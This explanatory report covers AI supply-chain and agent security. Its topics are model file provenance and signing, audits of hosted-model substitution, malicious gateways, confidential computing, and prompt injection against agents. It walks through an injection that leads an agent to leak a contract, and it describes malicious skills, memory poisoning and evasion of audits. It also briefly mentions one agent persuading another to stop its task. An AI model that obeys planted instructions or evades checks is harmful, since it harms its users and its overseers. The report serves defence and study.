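The missing details matter because rounding can change the converted file, just as it can make two training runs differ. Conversion searches for the scale that best fits each block of weights. Some processors round once instead of twice when they multiply and then add, and this difference can change which scale is chosen. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format. Once they supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the list of how strongly to compress each part, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five matched on Arm processors.

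One compiler setting produced identical files on every machine tested with a negligible loss of quality (perplexity rose by 0.06%), but the conversion program does not use it by default. Without it, a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide tampering among them. In one calibration, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights went unnoticed, and the statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit at all. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues planted altered a tenth of that share, though they did not hide it in a compressed copy.

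Repeating the conversion exposes a dishonest converter but not a dishonest model developer. A faithful conversion of a malicious original produces the file the attacker wanted people to have.

### Lists of components

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. For the office manager's agent, it would name the model and its hash, the model it was fine-tuned from, the datasets, and the libraries that run it. When one component turns out to be corrupt, a company can search its lists for every affected system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that software companies already use, can hold such lists. With complete lists, investigators could have found the models trained on LAION-5B by searching.

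Complete lists need information that few publishers supply. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 Hugging Face models. Publishers named a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, so the 29.6% figure somewhat understates honest disclosure. Almost every language model had a training dataset, so at least nine in ten of these entries omit information a buyer would want.

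The formats also have gaps. Some conversions use a sample of text to decide which weights to preserve most carefully, so the choice of sample can influence the result. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined, including CycloneDX's, requires a record linking this sample to the finished file. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, records a hash of the conversion program. The hash identifies the program, but a checker on another kind of computer can't use it to work out how to build an equivalent one.

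Publishers write these lists themselves, so they can leave out a model that theirs was built on. Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes this kind of layering as typical of the industry. A dishonest uploader can also present a modified copy of someone else's model as original work.

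### Testing weights for family resemblance

A model's weights contain evidence of which model it was derived from, and this evidence is harder to edit than a model card. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models and estimates whether one was derived from the other or both came from a common model.

The kit first compares the models' settings files, which takes milliseconds. If two models have identical architecture specifications, it classes them as related and stops. This saves a lot of computing, but it is the weaker half of the test, because a settings file describes a network's shape, not where its weights came from. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also all build models from the same standard parts. Someone who trained a new model to another's exact specifications could in principle produce a false match.

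When the settings leave doubt, the kit loads the weights and measures five things:

- the geometry of the token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token inside the model
- the sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often each word occurred in training
- the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the strength of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer
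- the direct similarity of weights in corresponding positions

The last measure is the easiest to work through. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

A model with the three weights (0.30, −0.20, 0.50) might have (0.31, −0.19, 0.50) after light fine-tuning, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.9997. A separately trained model might have (−0.10, 0.40, 0.22) in the same positions. The products with the original weights are −0.03, −0.08 and 0.11, which add up to zero, so the similarity is zero. These numbers were chosen to cancel exactly, but over millions of weights, chance agreements and disagreements nearly cancel out.

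The kit combines the five measures into a score between 0 and 1, and calls two models related above 0.70. It leaves shared tokenizers out of the score, because StableLM and Pythia use the same one without sharing any weights. Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It got 107 of the 111 right, and the published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and falsely matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and every compressed copy. The errors came from drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width. An uploader could rebuild a model this way to hide its ancestry, but would probably lose some of its quality. To identify unknown models, the kit includes fingerprints of about 150 base models, so it won't find a match for a model descended from any other.

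The test works because its measures survive fine-tuning, but this also means it can't detect tampering, since a copy of Qwen with a backdoor is still a close relative of Qwen. A company could use the kit to find out that a supposedly original model is a modified Qwen, and would then know which official files to compare it with.

### Provenance before behaviour

In joint guidance on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use a signature to confirm that a model file is the published one before testing what the model does. If a model is unsigned, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk. Their reason, quoted by Help Net Security, is that behavioral testing shows only how a model behaves and can't establish what it is, however much testing is done.

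Test results apply only to the file that was tested, so they don't cover a different file that goes into service. Tests are also poor at finding a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know, whereas comparing hashes catches any change made after signing, however small. A company can get part of this benefit without the model maker's help by hashing the file it tested and refusing to run any other, but it still won't know who made the file.

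A signature does not show that a model is safe, because a maker whose training data was poisoned would unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor. An intruder who controls the maker's release process could also get a genuine signature, as LiteLLM's attackers did. Signing is most useful against someone who alters a model after its release, including an intruder at the hub. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had changed published weights, anyone who checked them against a publisher's earlier signature would have detected the change.

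Signed records have the same limit. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that makers also sign claims about a model's training process or its score on a particular test. A downloader can then be sure who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but still has to trust the maker that it is true. The coalition relies on reputation, expecting downloaders to stop trusting a maker who signs false claims. That may work for a large company with a reputation to protect, but an uploader with a new account has little to lose.

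The advice therefore suits companies that choose among a few established publishers. A company that applied it to all of Hugging Face would probably have to record an open risk for most models. Those records would be accurate, but they would not help the company choose between two unsigned models.

### If the signature scheme fails

Signing uses a hash to reveal changes and public-key cryptography to tie the manifest to the signer. The public key must be available to everyone, so the scheme is secure only while nobody can work out the private key from it or forge a signature without the private key.

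On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Three days before the announcement, US security agencies had urged government and business to upgrade quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

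Since the companies did not name the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures on models. If they do, an attacker who learned the method could sign any file as NVIDIA, and the file would pass every downloader's signature check. Hashes would still work, so a company that had recorded a model's hash before the weakness became usable could still recognise that file without a signature.

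Model signing has no clearly documented post-quantum option. Neither the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues nor the Coalition for Secure AI's guide mentions post-quantum signatures, but both date from 2025 and the software may have changed since. Switching should be fairly easy, because the signature is in its own file and the standard already accepts several kinds of key and certificate. Model makers could sign the same manifest again with a new algorithm without changing the weights.

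Downloaders would have to change too. A program that accepts both old and new signatures remains open to forgery because an attacker can forge the old kind, so it eventually has to reject old signatures. Any model that its maker has not re-signed by then, perhaps because the maker has closed its account, will count as unsigned.

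## Hosted models: which model answers and who can read the request

A hash or a signature helps only someone who has the model file. Most people just send text to a service, whose host could run a different model from the one it sells and can read everything they send.

### Comparing a service with the real model

Hosts have a commercial reason to substitute models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a host that sells access to a model with 405 billion weights but runs the 70-billion-weight version, or a heavily compressed copy of the larger one, to save memory and computing power. A host may also reroute requests for a busy model to a less busy variant. A single answer doesn't reveal the switch, because a smaller model answers most questions sensibly and even the requested model words its answers differently each time.

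An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a method for open-weight models, where the auditor can run the original as a reference. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference and measures the distance between the two sets of answers:

D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are reference answers to a prompt, s and s′ are the service's answers to it, k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token, and E is the average. If the service runs the reference model, its answers match the reference answers as often as they match one another, and D is close to zero.

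Suppose each answer is one word long. The reference returns "blue" 90% of the time and "grey" 10%, while the service returns "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%. Two reference answers then match 82% of the time, two service answers 52%, and one of each 58%, so D = 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain a distance this large, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a D at least as large.

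Gao and colleagues sent 25 prompts an average of ten times each, for a total of 250 requests. With that many requests, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, though it did much worse on the mildest compression. In summer 2024, they spent less than $1 per endpoint to test 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a particular model) serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A host can also change a model's answers by configuring it badly, so this does not show that the 11 hosts were cheating.

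Asking the same question ten times is also unusual for a customer, so a dishonest host could recognise the audit and send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so the requests look like ordinary traffic. The auditor ranks each answer among many generated with the real model on their own machine. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest.

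A host can still replace only some of the answers. Honest hosts complicate the audit too, because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two effects, on the reasoning that settings shift all the answers together while a substitute produces individual answers that look odd. The test has four steps:

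1. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and calculates z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ². For each token, sₜ is its surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect of its own choice, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal.
2. The auditor picks the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to almost zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings.
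3. The auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If the variances in an answer add up to 100, for example, its tokens must be more than 30 units more surprising in total than the model expects.
4. The auditor flags the endpoint if the count exceeds what honest copies of the model produce under any of 16 to 19 common settings.

An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in service charges, plus a few minutes on the auditor's own graphics processor. On 26 endpoints that TokenRhythm judged honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. To measure detection, TokenRhythm mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed one. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with each host's default settings:

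| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Most of these rates are impressive, because replacing 10% of 200 answers leaves the auditor only about 20 to find. The test failed to detect substitution by the previous release of the same model when the answers came from the developer's own platform. That release has as many weights as the model it replaces, so a host would probably save little money by using it. TokenRhythm also adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions tried with 200 requests. A company presenting a rival method is not the ideal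 tester of the old ones, but the result suggests that much of the older tests' power came from assuming that every honest host uses the same settings.

All three tests need the claimed model's weights. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, an outsider can only compare a seller's answers with those of the official service. This comparison cannot show whether the developer itself has changed the model.

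### Gateways and resellers

Many requests reach a model through a gateway, also called a router or relay, which offers many companies' models through one address and one bill. Some gateways are established businesses, and others resell access cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell. Each connection is encrypted, but the gateway decrypts every request and response and encrypts it again before passing it on, so its operator can read and change both. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain in which a reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses a larger gateway, which calls the model's host. The customer chooses only the reseller and can't see the other three.

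*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. In tests of 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Some of the 187 papers may therefore report results for a model other than the one they name.

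Commercial gateways did better overall, but their results varied widely. Lin, Wan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise models from the way they solve problems (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of answers from the official service. Nine gateways offered GPT-5, and the classifier recognised between 89% and 97% of answers from five of them, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% from the other four. One gateway also charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own prices and token counts implied.

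In the most careful of these studies, *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through 20 relays and through the official services. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. One cheap relay got 70% of the Claude questions right, against 99% for the official service, and the gap was nearly as wide in a second test.

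That second test, 11 to 18 days later, changed the verdict for seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model. A customer who audits a relay once learns little about how it will behave next month. The method also often misses substitution by a closely related model. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna, it flagged the substitution only 4% of the time.

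Wu and colleagues also found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Account balances at one of them showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. The relay may have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which.

An intermediary, such as a router, can do more damage to an agent than to a chat, because an agent may carry out commands in the model's reply. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers with a sandboxed agent. Nine routers, one of them paid, rewrote the model's commands so that the agent would run the attacker's code. Seventeen used cloud credentials the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

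According to Crosley's account of the full study, two of the nine hid their attacks. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking a person and were working in one of two programming languages. Such hiding helps explain why Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers, since they sent isolated requests and never executed the replies. Most of the relays they tested were also more reputable businesses, with public prices and payment by card or PayPal. Liu and colleagues drew largely on Chinese-language marketplaces and free public lists, so their 2% rate of tampering does not apply to gateways in general.

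Liu and colleagues suggest that developers sign each reply, as a maker can sign a model file, so that the customer's software can reject an altered command. They found no major provider that does this. But a signature would not stop an intermediary from reading passwords that pass through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside protected hardware that its operator cannot inspect. The same technique can keep the model's host from reading requests.

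### Protected hardware, step by step

A model can't work on an encrypted request at a practical speed. Mathematical methods can prove which model answered without trusting any hardware, but they slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. With a thousandfold slowdown, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours.

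A trusted execution environment is a cheaper compromise. The chip sets aside an area whose memory even the server's operating system and administrators cannot read. The request is readable there and nowhere else. Remote attestation lets the user's device confirm this before it sends anything:

1. As the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software that will run. These hashes are called the measurement.
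2. The protected area creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The chip signs the measurement together with the public key, using a signing key rooted in the hardware.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the device encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the server's public key. Only the protected area can recover it.

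If the host changes the software by one byte, the measurement no longer matches and the device sends nothing.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Apple lists the approved software in a public log and can't remove an entry unnoticed. The servers have no remote login, even for Apple's staff in an emergency. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers. An attacker who broke into one server would see a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

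Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so phones may trust a version for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. The security company Trail of Bits raised the more basic objection in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the measurements, so the user still relies on Apple. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, on the service's 2026 extension to Google's data centres, partly answers this. Hardware from at least two independent manufacturers has to attest to the software wherever a corrupted component could leak user data, but Apple still decides which software its phones accept.

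Attestation can protect a model as well as a user. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design in which the model's owner, the user and the cloud company need not trust one another with their secrets. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a server with the right measurement, so a thief who copies the stored file cannot use it. The weights and the request must also travel from the main processor to the graphics processor, a separate device. Either the graphics processor decrypts them in a protected area of its own, or the main processor's protected area has to extend to it.

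Confidential computing now reduces performance only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% throughput loss on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrinks with larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a 1–3% loss on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low figure, but they also report that standard software without special configuration lost 30–40%. A host with that loss would need 1.4 to 1.7 times as many chips to serve the same customers.

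Physical access to the server is the main weakness. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, that used a device fitted between a server's processor and its memory to recover the keys that sign measurements. Someone with such a key can forge a measurement for an unprotected machine, and the user's device will accept it. These attacks need time alone with the hardware, which makes a dishonest host a greater threat than a burglar. Apple assumes that such attackers exist, so it photographs components before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks. On Google's premises, Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine. A customer who rents a protected server from an unknown company usually has no comparable assurance about physical security.

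Keeping requests private from the host can make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic traced distillers partly through the content of their requests, and a company that can't read requests loses that evidence unless it runs its detectors inside the protected area.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of the messages that carry it. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If each message holds one token and 120 bytes of fixed wrapping, an eavesdropper who sees a 123-byte message knows the token has three characters. The first message is one byte longer if the answer opens with "Yes" than if it opens with "No". Over several hundred tokens, the lengths form a pattern that depends on the subject.

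*Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can guess what a conversation is about from the sizes and arrival times of its network messages. The attack trains classifiers on these measurements to distinguish conversations on a chosen sensitive topic from unrelated ones. The eavesdropper only has to watch the network, as an internet provider or the operator of a public wireless network can. Protected hardware does not help, because the leak occurs outside it.

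If a service sends several tokens in each message, an observer can infer only their combined length, such as 20 characters from a 140-byte message. *Whisper Leak* found that models remained at risk even with this grouping, and *NetEcho* (2025) catalogued six kinds of leak across seven common ways of deploying chat services and their defences. A service could pad every message to the same size and send them at fixed intervals, or hold the answer back until it is complete. Padding uses more bandwidth, and a delayed answer makes the service feel slow.

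### A poisoned model behind a trustworthy service

A backdoor in the model's weights will pass every check in this chain, even if the host runs exactly the model it advertises, no intermediary touches the request, and protected hardware keeps the request private. The statistical tests will find a match because the auditor's reference copy has the same backdoor. The attestation will correctly report the hash of the poisoned file. The privacy protections would also hide the trigger, because the host keeps no record of requests for an investigator to search later.

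## How an agent is taken over by what it reads and installs

An agent can end up following a stranger's instructions even if every check on the model, the host and the connection succeeds, because its job includes reading what strangers write.

### One stream of text

A language model predicts each token from a single sequence of earlier tokens. For the office manager's agent, that sequence contains the company's standing instructions, her request, the supplier's email and the results of every tool the agent has used so far. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train the model to give instructions from the operator and the user more weight than the contents of an email. But the markers are tokens too, and training only changes how likely each prediction is. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in the email from influencing the answer as a sentence from the manager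 would.

A developer also can't simply train the model to ignore what it reads. If the supplier writes that the meeting has to be at a new office, the agent should put the new address in the calendar. Whether a sentence is useful information or a hostile order depends on what it asks for and who wrote it, and the model has only the text to judge by.

Databases used to have a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A visitor to a website types a database command into a box meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that language models have no such separation, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away as completely as SQL injection can.

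### From an email to a leaked contract

Suppose the email that the manager wants answered comes from an attacker posing as the supplier. The attacker asks about a delivery, proposes a meeting, and adds a paragraph, in type too faint for her to notice, claiming that the meeting can't go ahead until the supplier has a copy of the current contract.

1. The agent uses its mail tool to fetch the message. The tool returns all the text, including the faint paragraph, and the agent's software adds it to the sequence.
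2. The model predicts the next action. If the injection works, the paragraph reads like part of the task, and the likeliest next action is to search the mailbox for the contract.
3. The software runs the search, because the manager gave the agent access to her mail. The contract is now in the sequence too.
4. The model writes a friendly reply that offers Thursday and attaches the contract. The mail tool sends it.
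5. The manager reads that the agent has answered the supplier and put the meeting in her calendar, which is true.

The agent used only permissions it was supposed to have, and nobody stole a password or exploited a bug. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email and it sends the user's bank statements to an attacker. OpenAI advises people to give narrow instructions, since a broad one such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to pass as part of the task.

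Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described in 2025 three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: it can reach private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. The manager's agent meets all three, through the mailbox, the supplier's email and the reply. If any one had been missing, the theft would have failed. For example, an agent that could write only to colleagues could not have sent the contract outside the company.

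The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because an agent can leak data without sending a message. If it opens a web address that contains the stolen text, the site's owner receives the text in the request. Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without access to private data, so an operator also has to limit what the agent may do.

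### Tools and skills that agents install

Agents gain new abilities through add-ons. A tool server connects the agent to a service such as a mail provider. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, often with small programs included. An attacker can use either one in two ways. Its code runs with the agent's permissions, as any other package's does, and its descriptions and instructions enter the model's sequence, where they can carry an injection. The agent has more reason to follow a skill than an email because the user chose to install the skill.

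In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported a malicious tool server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark and had copied Postmark's open-source connector. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the next one added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher. By then people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. A user who inspected an early version would have found nothing wrong, but pinning that version would have kept the malicious one out.

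Malicious skills appeared in much larger numbers in early 2026, after OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became popular. In February, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills in ClawHub, the agent's public directory, and counted 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, in which the skills' instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" that was really a password stealer. The same month, another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory. It confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%, and found critical security flaws in 534.

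The two counts differ so much partly because nearly all of Koi's came from one campaign, so the result depends heavily on whether that campaign was still in the directory when a researcher copied it. Even Snyk's lower rate is about 65 times the one in 3,400 that researchers found among models on Hugging Face. A skill is much easier to make than a model, since its author only has to write a page of instructions.

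### Planted memories and other agents

Many agents save notes at the end of a task and load them into later ones. If an injection gets an agent to save a false note, such as a supplier's "new" bank details, the note can still do harm after the user deletes the email that carried the injection. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT's Mac application. A malicious web page caused ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory, and the application then sent the user's later conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. OpenAI closed the leak after Rehberger reported it.

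A planted note is hard to spot because the agent itself wrote it. Unless the software records where each note came from, neither the model nor an investigator can distinguish a fact the user supplied from one the agent read on a web page.

An agent can also be influenced by messages from other agents. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, described a simulation in 2025 in which two agents were working on a task together and one persuaded the other to take a break, with no attacker involved. In the OpenAI incident, one model regained control of the package cache using material that other agents had left there. An attacker who takes over one agent in a team could probably use it to mislead the rest, since they expect instructions from it.

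Teams of agents often mix strong and weak models to save money. Anthropic offers its cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 as a helper for the larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's strongest models in some injection tests. In another test, it was less resistant than both models it assists, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. If the small model reads web pages and summarizes them for the large one, an attacker can start with the small model, but the planted instruction then has to survive the summary and work on the large model.

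### One attempt or two hundred

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts. In 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack agents through the material they read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, described the results. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from a new round with 28 scenarios, in which a successful attack might leak private data, destroy files or make a payment. They kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

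Anthropic published results on this benchmark in July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
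| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test.

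Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. With an independent 3.1% chance per attempt, 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed at least once 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), nearly twice the measured rate. The gap was also wide for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On an earlier Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Apparently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, however many attempts are made.

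Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks through trial and error. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, about 45 of 8,000, but those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic could therefore accurately report either that about one attempt in 180 worked or that a persistent attacker broke about one scenario in three.

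Anthropic considers the test generous to the attacker, because a real attacker does not know exactly how the target agent is set up and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for an attacker who keeps emailing the same office manager, but it applies less to a public web page. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will obey, all from a single page. The test was also easier on Opus 5 in one respect, because Shade had developed its coding attacks against earlier models.

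### Layered defences and the case that training is enough

Developers combine several defences because they do not expect any single one to stop every attack. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the operator and the user outrank text from a web page or an email. Separate AI monitors look for injections, and the company can update these monitors faster than it can retrain a model. Code runs in a sandbox to limit the damage. The agent asks for confirmation before a purchase, and on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, it stops if the user switches to another tab. Users can also have it browse without logging in to their accounts, so that it cannot access the private data in them.

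Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some of its products also use a classifier that checks the model's next action and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both. Against Shade, the probes alone cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four. On Mythos 5, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. That rise is probably chance, since such small counts are unstable.

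OpenAI called prompt injection a "hard, open problem" in November 2025 and said a month later that it may never be fully solved. The National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. It advises that if the model itself can't guarantee a security boundary, designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can then do.

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, however. In February 2026 Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt attackers had broken 78.6% of the scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In July, Shade broke one of the 14 scenarios in the equivalent test of Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from the Opus 5 system card that no attack succeeded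 in any of 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also describes an automated attacker, a model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses the attacks to make its products more robust. The company says its newest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, as Anthropic's had. This approach could keep training ahead of human attackers if the automated attacker finds the kinds of attack that people would.

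A score of zero may not last, though. In February no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. By July Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts on the newer Opus 4.8, and in 17.44% when the model did not reason before acting. Either the attacker had improved or the newer model was weaker, and in both cases a company would have been wrong to rely on February's result. A sample of 129 scenarios can also miss rare failures. If attackers could break 2% of all possible scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 7% of the time.

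Training has made successful prompt injection much rarer in the best models, but it has not produced the kind of guarantee that ended SQL injection for careful programmers. This protection may be enough for an agent that drafts replies for one office, but not for one that can move large sums without anyone's approval, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record, about four times the size of the previous record. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money and says it will cover its customers' losses.

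Most of what is known comes from Binance's initial report of 3 November. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the campaign began in June. An engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they offered another employee a fake job, and the coding assignment for the interview infected that employee's work computer.

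On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy containers (packaged programs) on the company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a script that started the theft. Transfers were still going out almost four hours after the first one, according to Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack*.

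Press coverage has added details that Binance's report does not establish. A person familiar with the incident told reporters that the tampered Homebrew had appeared as an advertisement above the real one in search results. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited a "flaw" in the AI tool, but the Binance statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) also say that the tool gave the attackers control of the engineers' wallets. The Block says it gave them control of the devices, which fits better with the permission the attackers found on one device.

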